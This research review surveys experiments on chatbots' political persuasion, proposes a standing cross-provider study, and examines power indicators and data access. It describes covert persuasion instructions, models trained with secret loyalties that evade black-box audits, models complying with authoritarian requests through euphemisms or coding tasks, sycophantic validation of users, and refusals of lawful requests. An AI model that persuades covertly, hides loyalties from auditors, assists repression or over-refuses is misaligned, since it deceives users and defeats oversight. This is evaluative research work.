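In most of these experiments, researchers instruct a chatbot to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. When the researchers contacted some of the participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

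Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, whereas tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than half a point. But the more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to invent information made more false claims but persuaded no better. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making so many claims, so a company that trains a model to be convincing could make it less accurate without intending to.

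*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved people by more than ten points, perhaps because few held firm views on the subject. Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to the facts.

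*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) came closest to comparing providers. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) had tested older models and found no evidence that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues found that newer chatbots were more persuasive than the advertisements. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents rose by 20 percentage points after conversations with chatbots and by 13.5 points after a campaign-style video.

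That November, the researchers randomly assigned 6,157 people to one of four companies' models or to a placebo. Each model argued against the participant's view on college fees for immigrants or on the minimum wage. For some participants, the researchers simply told the model to persuade, and for others they told it to rely on information. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who supported the position it argued for.

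| Model | Both instructions | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude ranked first overall and Grok last, and the order was the same on both issues. But the standard errors range from 2 to 5 points, so the experiment cannot reliably distinguish models ranked next to each other. GPT-5 had the highest estimate under the plain instruction, and readers can't interpret a ranking like this without knowing what the researchers told the models to do. The experiment shows what the models can do for someone who wants to persuade, and all four companies' chatbots may still give balanced answers to ordinary questions.

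### Chatbots asked for information

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested this more ordinary kind of use in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They had 1,147 UK residents research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Some participants used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and the others used a search engine. All participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after their research.

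Researching a topic widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by about 0.26 points. The chatbots' effect differed from search's by 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the two were equally good, but the interval is also consistent with chatbots being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. Chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the others. One author worked at Anthropic, whose model the study tested, a conflict of interest that a standing independent body would have to avoid.

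Researching the topics made people's views more progressive by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. If chatbot users had been compared only with people who had done no research, the chatbots could easily have seemed responsible for the shift.

American studies have found similar results. *AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports two nationally representative experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People learned more with ChatGPT than with no help, but not substantially more than with Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others a digital version of the guide. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions and made them less overconfident. It is less clear how long such learning lasts. Metaxa and Engler also cite research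 suggesting that people may gain shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from searching the web.

A chatbot can change people's opinions while informing them. For *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues first asked 31 models questions drawn from congressional votes, Supreme Court cases and a voter survey. Many of the models that looked moderate on average gave strongly partisan answers in opposite directions, which cancelled out. Mistral Nemo's answers, for example, were strongly liberal on healthcare and abortion and strongly conservative on gun control and the police.

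Aldahoul and colleagues at NYU Abu Dhabi recruited 1,500 Americans and chose a few models that each had extreme views on the topic being discussed. Each participant answered four policy questions, and whether a chat box appeared beside each one was random. The models had not been told to persuade, and about two-thirds of participants' messages were requests for information. People who had the chat box were still 5 percentage points more likely to give the model's answer, and 8 points more likely on policing. Political interest and experience with chatbots made no detectable difference. A typical chatbot would probably have a smaller effect, because the team chose models with extreme views. Some of the effect may also have come from thinking about the issue for longer, since chatbot users had to spend at least three minutes on each question, while the control group spent only about 16 seconds.

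### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these studies except the California one, researchers asked people to discuss or research politics in a single sitting. Outside a study, most people rarely bring up politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for a suitable moment in the conversation before trying to persuade people.

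Researchers built a chatbot service on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, with web search, voice and a phone app. After people had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

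The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by an estimated 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign would have shifted it by an estimated 1 point or so, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

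This is partly because the chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. In a typical conversation that mentioned the policy, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and a passing remark is probably much less convincing than a sustained argument.

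Users rated the secretly instructed chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to push users more forcefully to have a larger effect, and that this would make it easier to catch. Outsiders could detect hidden persuasion by monitoring a chatbot's answers, because the persuasion has to appear in the text.

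This is the best evidence so far that short experiments overstate the danger, but it covers only one policy and a deliberately restrained instruction. A company could instead train the model to be persuasive, or a political group could influence the sources the model consults. People may also start asking chatbots more political questions, which would create more opportunities to influence them. Velez and colleagues accept that even small effects could matter in a close election.

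### A standing cross-provider experiment

None of these studies shows how publicly available chatbots affect people over months of normal use. A standing body could find out by running a cross-provider experiment every year. The body would randomly assign participants to one of five companies' chatbots or to a control group, and pay for any subscriptions.

The experiment needs a control group because all five chatbots might push people in the same direction, which comparing them with each other would not reveal. People who avoid chatbots altogether would give the clearest contrast, but they are hard to recruit and even harder to retain. A group that uses web search would show what happens when people switch from search to chatbots, which is the more practical question. This group would need a search page without AI summaries, since otherwise it would be using a chatbot too.

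Researchers also have to decide which version of each chatbot to test. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o, released under the same name seven months apart. They found that the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. So an update halfway through an experiment could change what the researchers are measuring. They can prevent this by building their own app on a fixed version from the API, but its answers may differ from the real product's. A sensible design would give most participants the real products and a smaller group the fixed versions. Researchers would also ask the real products the same test questions every day to detect changes. If the two groups' results diverge, the daily answers may show when the product changed.

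The researchers should publicly register the outcomes they will measure before they begin. To measure knowledge, they could ask participants about recent events and include false claims popular on the left and on the right. To measure attitudes, they should cover several issues and record each chatbot's position on each in advance, as Aldahoul and colleagues did, so that opposite shifts do not cancel out. They should also check whether users of the same chatbot become more alike in their views, which an average would not reveal.

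Researchers need to ask separately about trust in the chatbot, the news media and public institutions, because a person may come to trust one more and another less. To measure reliance, they could plant an error in a practice answer and see who checks it, or take the chatbot away for the last week of the experiment and test how well people find information without it. They should measure practical help as well as opinions, for example whether the chatbot helped someone fill in a benefits form correctly. In the real conversations analysed in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political messages.

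The registered plan should also commit the researchers to follow-ups, perhaps one month and six months after the experiment ends. Velez and colleagues had planned a second final survey but dropped it because the effect in the first was small. That was a reasonable way to save money, but nobody knows whether the effect later faded or grew. They published a list of this and five other departures from their plan, and a standing body should do the same.

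Consent is simpler when researchers test ordinary products, because there is no secret instruction to hide. Participants still need to know that the study concerns information and opinions, that a chatbot may be wrong or one-sided, and who will read their conversations. The wording of the consent form can affect the result. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a general warning before the conversation helped people resist persuasion. If every group reads the same form, the comparison stays fair, but the effects may be smaller than among people who never read one. Participants should also be able to keep health or family conversations out of the data, and should get a full explanation of the study afterwards.

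Some people will use chatbots other than the one they were assigned. Researchers should keep them in the analysis, because they may be the most enthusiastic or most dissatisfied users, and removing them would make the groups less comparable. The main analysis should compare everyone by the group they were randomly assigned to. A second analysis can estimate the effect on people who followed the assignment by dividing the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in use. In the basic-income experiment, assignment raised the share of people who received the argument by 51 percentage points, and dividing the 0.034 difference in outcomes by 0.51 gives the figure of about 0.068. This estimate is valid only if the assignment affects people solely through what they use. That condition would fail if, for example, annoyance at losing a favourite chatbot changed how someone answered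 the trust questions.

### How many people the experiment needs

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the body measures attitudes on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between a provider and the control group. The number of people in each group, or arm, is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 2² ≈ 2,450

The 1.96 reflects a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 an 80% chance of detection. Five providers and a control group make six arms, or about 14,700 people. Even if no chatbot had any effect, at least one of the five comparisons with the control group would produce a false alarm in roughly a fifth of experiments. Dividing the 5% risk among the five comparisons replaces 1.96 with 2.58 and raises the number of people needed to about 3,650 per arm.

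| Assumptions | People per arm | Six arms |
|---|---|---|
| 2-point difference, no correction | 2,450 | 14,700 |
| Corrected for five comparisons | 3,650 | 21,900 |
| Corrected, and 19% miss the final survey | 4,500 | 27,000 |
| Corrected, for a 1-point difference | 14,600 | 87,600 |
| Corrected, for a 2-point difference, when earlier answers explain half the variation | 1,830 | 11,000 |

In the basic-income experiment, 19% of participants missed the final survey. The dropout rate was almost the same in every group, so it made the results less precise but probably did not bias them. If users of one chatbot dropped out more often than users of another, the remaining groups might no longer be comparable.

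An effect of two points may be optimistic for ordinary chatbots. The effect of hidden persuasion that Velez and colleagues found would be about 0.85 points on this scale. They could detect such a small effect with 2,566 people because they had asked the same people about basic income several times before the experiment. Most of the variation in the final answers reflected what people already thought, and the researchers could subtract it. Their standard error was 0.018, compared with about 0.04 for a simple comparison of groups that size. The earlier surveys therefore improved precision as much as making the sample four or five times as large. They help most when measuring stable attitudes, and much less when measuring knowledge of events that happen after those surveys.

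An experiment needs more participants when some of them don't follow their assignment. If 90% of people in the chatbot arms use a chatbot but 30% of the control group do too, a true effect of 2 points appears as a difference of only 1.2 points, and the required sample rises from 3,650 to about 10,100 people per arm. It may be cheaper to pay participants well for following the assignment than to recruit more of them. Comparing the five companies' chatbots would also require larger groups, because there are ten possible pairs and the differences between chatbots are probably smaller than the difference between using a chatbot and using none.

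Velez and colleagues paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and $10 for the final survey. At those rates, an eight-week experiment with 21,900 people would cost about $920,000 in payments alone.

### What companies and outsiders can do

OpenAI could give a random half of ChatGPT's users a different version and compare the two halves, with far more participants than any outsider could recruit. But both halves would still use ChatGPT, so the company would learn how a change affects its users, not how ChatGPT compares with Claude or a search engine. It also cannot normally see what its users do on other services. A company could pay people to use rivals' products, but it would be evaluating its own product.

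Outsiders can run much of such an experiment without the companies' permission. They can recruit participants, buy subscriptions, randomise who uses which product, survey people afterwards and, with participants' consent, collect their conversations. But they need the companies' help to stop a consumer product from changing during the experiment, see all its hidden instructions or test a change to the real product on its existing users. Companies could keep an old version available until an experiment ends, or make an agreed change for users who volunteer, as Meta did for academics who studied the 2020 US election.

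Even with that help, paid volunteers differ from the public. Velez and colleagues invited almost five million registered voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants were more Democratic and voted more often than registered voters overall. Weighting can correct for party and age, but not for whatever makes someone willing to spend three months on a study. Paying people to have ten conversations a week also makes them heavier users than they might otherwise be. Three months is also a short time for studying whether people who grow up with chatbots fail to learn to check sources.

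Some effects never show up as differences between individuals. Metaxa and Engler cite an analysis of the largest political forum on Reddit, which found that after ChatGPT's release, ideological divisions grew while toxicity and hostility between the two sides fell. Forum members who have never used a chatbot read the same posts as everyone else, so an experiment that assigned members to different chatbots would miss most of this change. A before-and-after comparison can detect it but cannot rule out other causes, such as an election. Researchers could instead randomise whole towns or colleges, so that people who influence one another are in the same group. With a few dozen towns instead of thousands of individuals, they could detect only large effects. They would still miss changes that reach every town at once, such as a national newspaper closing because its readers ask chatbots for the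 news.

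## Measuring effects on power

An experiment can show that a chatbot changed people's minds, but not who could choose the direction of the change. The eight weeks of hidden persuasion hardly changed anyone's view of basic income. But a few researchers were able to give hundreds of people's chatbots a secret political aim just by editing the instructions, and a large developer could do the same to millions.

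Researchers use "power" for at least four things, and evidence about one is of little use in assessing the others. Developers may be able to steer what the public reads, governments may be able to steer the models, a model may help someone seize or abuse power, and users may hand their own decisions over to a model. The table gives a possible indicator for each.

| Question | Indicator | Method | Main weakness |
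|---|---|---|---|
| How far can developers steer what the public reads? | Changes in answers after a company changes its model, and how many people get them | Repeated questions, usage shares, records of who can change the model | Power that a company has not used leaves no trace in the answers |
| How far can governments steer models? | The gap between answers about a government in its own language and in another | The same questions in several languages, searches of training data | Language gaps can have other causes |
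| How far do models help people seize or abuse power? | The share of such requests that a model helps with | Staged requests, some of them disguised | Helping in a test gives nobody any real power |
| How far do users hand over their own decisions? | The share of conversations in which the user lets the model judge or decide | Classifying real conversations | A conversation rarely shows what the user did next |

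### How far developers can steer answers

According to *AI's Political Architecture*, Elon Musk pushed through hasty changes to Grok that led it to adopt a range of extreme views. An outsider can estimate part of a company's power over its model's political views by putting the same political questions to the company's public chatbot and to the same model through the API. If the answers differ, the chatbot's default instructions or filters are probably responsible. But any slant from training will appear in both sets of answers.

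Comparing different companies' models doesn't isolate the effect of the companies' choices. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl et al., 2026) found that models from different regions rated political figures differently. But a model's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and the laws it has to follow, and the study could not easily separate these influences.

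A model's behaviour may favour its owner even if the owner did not intend it. In July 2025, people discovered that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said it had not intended this and that the behaviour arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

Unused power is even harder to measure. Hall points out in *The Dictatorship Eval* that the head of an AI company who could change its model at will would have tremendous power, but no test of the public model would reveal it. An auditor could instead find out how many employees can change the default instructions, whether a second person has to approve each change, and whether the company keeps a log that nobody can edit. These facts would show how many people could make such a change alone, though not what any of them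 intends to do.

### Why concentration of use is not influence

Steering matters more when one company has most of the users. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Suppose five providers have 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5% of chatbot use:

50² + 20² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 2,500 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 3,250

The five providers here are about as concentrated as three equal ones, which would score 3,333 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Five equal providers would score 2,000 and a monopoly 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated, but they are meant to assess competition between sellers, not effects on public opinion.

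The index can be a misleading measure of influence because people use different providers' chatbots for different things. Suppose politics makes up 1% of conversations with the largest provider, 5% with the next largest and 2% with the rest. The largest provider then has 24% of political conversations, and the next largest has 48%. The index for political use is about 3,150, almost the same as before, although a different company leads.

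The index also depends on whether market share is counted by company or by model. If the two smallest companies both run their chatbots on the leader's model, the shares by model are 65, 20 and 15%, and the index rises to 4,850. Competition does not guarantee variety, either. In Hall's study of Japan, every model directed left-of-centre voters to the same party, so dividing the users among more companies would not have changed which party these voters were directed to.

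To estimate influence, researchers would have to combine usage, the answers people get, and the effect of those answers. Suppose that in a country of 10 million voters, 8% ask chatbots about an election, half of these use the leading provider, and its slant changes the votes of 1% of that half. The slant would then change 4,000 votes. The provider's share is only one of the numbers in this calculation, and the persuasion effect, which has to be measured in experiments, is much less certain.

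### Searching for hidden loyalties

Someone with access to a company's training systems could also steer its model in secret. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a *secret loyalty* as an undisclosed disposition, deliberately built into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists foreign states and insiders among those who might plant one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that open favouritism is a lesser problem because public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with it.

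In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise, then tested whether auditors would catch this loyalty. Five techniques that rely only on a model's output detected nothing, even when the questions took those circumstances into account. When the questions named the politician instead, the best technique succeeded in five of 30 attempts (17%) on one of the models.

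An auditor who doesn't know the beneficiary could test a list of suspects, but testing 50 suspects in 100 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 100,000 conversations. Checking the training data was more promising. When planted examples made up an eighth of the data, an AI monitor rated seven of the 100 examples it read at its highest level of concern, and five of those were planted. These are small samples, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might be able to disguise the data.

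Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, had more success with a broader set of behaviours. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties, and had an AI agent try to identify them. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat, and in 58% with its best tool, which generated many varied prompts. It could make ten guesses per run, and some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in normal conversation, unlike a narrow loyalty.

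Tools for reading the models' internals helped less than the best prompting tools. This somewhat weakens the case for white-box access, though the agent often failed to make good use of the evidence its tools produced. An auditor looking for hidden loyalties may learn more from the training data than from the model's internals. An outside monitor normally sees neither, so it cannot rule out a hidden loyalty.

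### How governments influence models

Governments can steer models by law. Pan and Xu describe Chinese regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. The Oversight Board counted models' refusals to criticise a government, which are one possible sign of such pressure. Governments can also apply pressure less openly. In an article for the Foundation for American Innovation, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman note that the US executive branch awards contracts to AI companies, controls their access to chips through export licences and can bring antitrust cases against them. A company might adjust its model to please officials without being asked, which would leave no order for an auditor to find.

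A government can influence a foreign company's model without dealing with the company. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of how this happens. The researchers first searched a public collection of web pages, of the kind that developers use for training, for text that overlapped with about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese-language pages matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread elsewhere on the web.

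Companies do not publish their training data, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for traces of the articles in commercial models. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, and the models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases. This rate was at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web.

The third study tested whether training a model on state media changes its answers. The researchers trained Llama 2, an open model, further on state-scripted news, other state-controlled news or general Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on the most scripted news described China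 as a democratic country. The other texts also made the model's answers more favourable, but by less.

The other three studies compared answers across languages, which anyone with access to a chatbot can do. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English and translated the answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know the original language of each answer, then chose the one more favourable to the government. They picked the answer to the question in Chinese 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. The fifth study found the same pattern in several commercial models, using questions from real users.

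The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or were slightly more critical in the local language.

These gaps have other possible explanations. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China even without state influence, and a model may adapt its answer to the audience that a language suggests. The training experiment makes it less likely that the first explanation fully accounts for the gaps, because scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text. However, a commercial model may not respond to scripted news as Llama 2 did. In the 37-country study, press freedom may also correlate with other differences, such as how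 much text exists in each language. That study used AI models to judge the answers, and each judge came from the same company as the models it judged.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive but argue that state influence best explains the results of all six together. They lack a commercial model trained without state-controlled media for comparison. They also note that a company could remove the language gap by secretly translating every question into English. The indicator would then show no problem, even though any influence on the English answers would remain. The audits included models as old as GPT-3.5, but they have since replicated three of the six studies with newer models and published the results on a companion website.

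### Whether models help people abuse power

Andrew Hall's Dictatorship Eval tests what a model does when someone asks for help with an authoritarian project. Hall wrote 138 scenarios that draw on historical methods of repression. Some involve repression by governments, such as building a system to identify protest organisers by their faces. Others involve misconduct by AI companies, such as rigging a model to hide safety problems from inspectors or searching user data for the company's critics. The scenarios have six levels of difficulty. The easiest is a direct request, the middle levels use euphemisms and longer conversations, and the hardest asks for an innocent-looking change to a program whose purpose is clearly repressive.

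In March 2026 Hall tested five models, using AI judges to score how far each one resisted. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, including one to design a court reform that would end judicial independence while seeming to modernise the courts. DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%, and with all requests when they were made over several turns. Every model was more compliant when the requests used euphemisms.

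The differences almost disappeared when the request was a coding task. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database, and Claude added logging to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics. Claude refused to improve a program for targeting dissidents, but such refusals were very rare.

Compliance in this test shows that a model can break its developer's published rules and may overlook the purpose of the code it is editing. It doesn't show that the help mattered, since a government that can build a social credit system can probably find someone to fix a bug. Even if the model refuses, a determined dictator might find a way around the refusal, and someone inside the company could retrain the model.

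It is also unclear how often models should refuse. Hall sets out the case that powerful models need good values to avoid becoming tools for bad actors. The opposing case is that a request to "streamline content moderation workflows" may be ordinary administration, and that a private company should not overrule an elected government. Hall thinks both sides are partly right and wants models to at least recognise what they are building. In a later run with 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none, according to Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*. The 91% is less impressive if Fable 5 also refuses legitimate police or court work. A standing body should therefore pair each authoritarian request with a similar lawful one and report both refusal rates.

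Publishing the scenarios lets others check the test but also lets companies train their models on them. Anthropic has begun to use the test to train and evaluate its models, and Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it than its predecessors. *Free Systems trains Claude directly*, a post from Hall's research group, welcomes this and calls for new scenarios that stay secret until the models have been tested.

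Two other tests vary the circumstances in which a model is used. *PowerBench* (2026) measures whether a model's help with shifting power depends on who is asking, in which language, and whom the request would affect. Language may well matter, since *PowerBench* cites research by Piedrahita and colleagues in which eight models became more favourable to authoritarian figures when asked in Mandarin. *AuAu* (2026) combines psychological questionnaires with decisions in invented situations and realistic tasks. It found authoritarian tendencies in every model tested, and a model's country of origin did not predict them. A simple authoritarian instruction from whoever was running the model greatly strengthened these tendencies, and only two of 17 models resisted it. A business or ministry that builds a service on a model could write such an instruction, and the service's users would never see it.

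### What users hand over

People can lose control of their decisions without anyone trying to take it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. One example is a person who cares about a forest but has no time to write to the planners. If a model drafts the letter and gets the person's position wrong, the person loses some say over the forest.

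The researchers could rarely tell someone's true values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, usually because the model endorsed what the user already believed. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software.

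About 0.018% of conversations showed signs that users had already acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The figure is probably an underestimate, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, so training models to maximise user approval might make the problem worse.

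Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, and the study used the company's own models to grade its product. The model's ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-step scale. Severe cases are also so rare that a few wrong ratings in every thousand could outnumber them. The researchers have published their grading instructions, so outsiders could apply them to other companies' chatbots if they had the conversations. Asking a chatbot what to do may be sensible delegation, as when most drivers rely on satellite navigation, and a single conversation seldom shows whether the person could still decide alone. Outsiders would therefore also need to follow the same people over time.

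Organisations, including AI developers, also delegate decisions to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes developers' growing reliance on AI agents to run research. Conversations with a consumer chatbot provide no information about this kind of delegation.

### Why this work lags behind

Researchers have not agreed on what to measure. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, a prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values is empowered within that situation. Someone who studies political power would start from the fact that the prisoner is locked up. *PowerBench* cites a definition of extreme concentration that requires a group to gain power, disempower others and entrench its position, but it measures only how willing a model is to help.

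The effects may also take years to appear. Chinese state media had been publishing large amounts of text online long before people could ask chatbots about it. If people gradually stop forming their own opinions or local newspapers close, a yearly survey might show little change until the loss is hard to reverse.

Even then, researchers would have no similar society without chatbots to compare with. They can instead train small models with and without a certain kind of text, as Waight and colleagues did, or study places that lose access to a chatbot for a while. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but only for about a month, which may be long enough to detect changes in how people work but too short to detect changes in who governs them.

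The choice of indicator is political. An American conservative might start with left-wing slant, a progressive with the market share of a few rich companies, and a government with the influence of its foreign rivals. Anyone who writes a test of authoritarian requests has to decide which court reforms count as authoritarian. Waight and colleagues faced a similar problem when they ranked countries by press freedom, because a government with a poor ranking could reject the index. They repeated the analysis with other measures of press freedom and got similar results.

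A standing body could do the same, and could have people of different politics choose the indicators before anyone sees the results. It should publish the indicators separately, because combining them into one score would require deciding how many regretted text messages are as serious as one biased answer about a president, and it couldn't determine that from data.

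## Access to usage data, and protection for outside researchers

AI Watchman recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals about abortion in September 2025, but its researchers could not tell how many people this had affected. Only OpenAI knew how many users had asked about abortion that week and how many had received a refusal. An outside monitor sees only the answers to its own questions. The companies hold the real conversations and know how many people received a given answer and which version of the model produced it. They also run experiments on their users and don't have to publish the results.

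Outsiders can learn from these data in four ways. A company can study the data and publish a summary, or it can let academics join the study. Users can donate their own conversations, and the law can compel a company to share its data.

| Route | Who chooses the question | Who sees the raw data | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run study | The company | The company's staff or its models | The company |
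| Joint study, as with Meta in 2020 | Academics, within limits the company sets | The company's staff | Academics, after the company's privacy and legal checks |
| Donated or captured conversations | Researchers | Researchers, with users' consent | Researchers |
| Access compelled by European law | Researchers, if the question concerns a risk named in the law | Researchers approved by a regulator | Researchers, who must make their results free to read |

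Most of the evidence on how well these routes work comes from social media, where researchers have been trying to get similar data for more than a decade.

### Studies that companies run themselves

Anthropic's study of disempowerment used the company's own records. At the rate it reported, about 1,100 of the conversations it examined carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, which is more cases than an outsider could easily collect. Models did most of the reading, so staff saw less private material. A company can protect users further by having a model strip out names and group similar conversations, then showing staff only summaries of the larger groups.

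Privacy protections of this kind don't help outsiders check the findings. The company also chooses the question, and it can drop a study if it dislikes the results. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published selectively. Its researchers reported that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote, but the public learned from leaked documents about the company's research on how Instagram harms teenagers' mental health.

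Outsiders can rarely prove that a company is hiding a particular result. In one paper, Facebook employees reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several important accounts. Hate speech was falling on other platforms too, and readers could not tell whether the bans were the first remedy Facebook had tried or the first that seemed to work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on a remedy that failed. They suggest that journals require companies to register studies and get independent ethical approval, which would show how much research companies start but never publish. An AI company could likewise register its usage studies with a standing independent body before anyone looks at the data.

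### The Meta election studies of 2020

In the spring of 2020, Meta and a group of academics began planning a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American presidential election. Some participants stopped using the platforms for a while, and others saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the order set by Meta's algorithm. The team surveyed participants repeatedly and planned 17 papers.

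Two academics with existing ties to Meta led the outside team. They could choose colleagues only from people who had taken part in Social Science One, an earlier Meta data-sharing programme. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the design, the analysis and the wording of the papers. Meta could object if a plan threatened users' privacy or broke a legal obligation. It also refused to let the academics invent and test new features.

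Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's official observer. He sat in on 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews, and described the experience in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023). The academics never had the raw data about individual users on their own computers. They checked the code and watched over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it. They could have seen and checked the raw data by becoming temporary Meta employees, but decided that this would compromise their independence.

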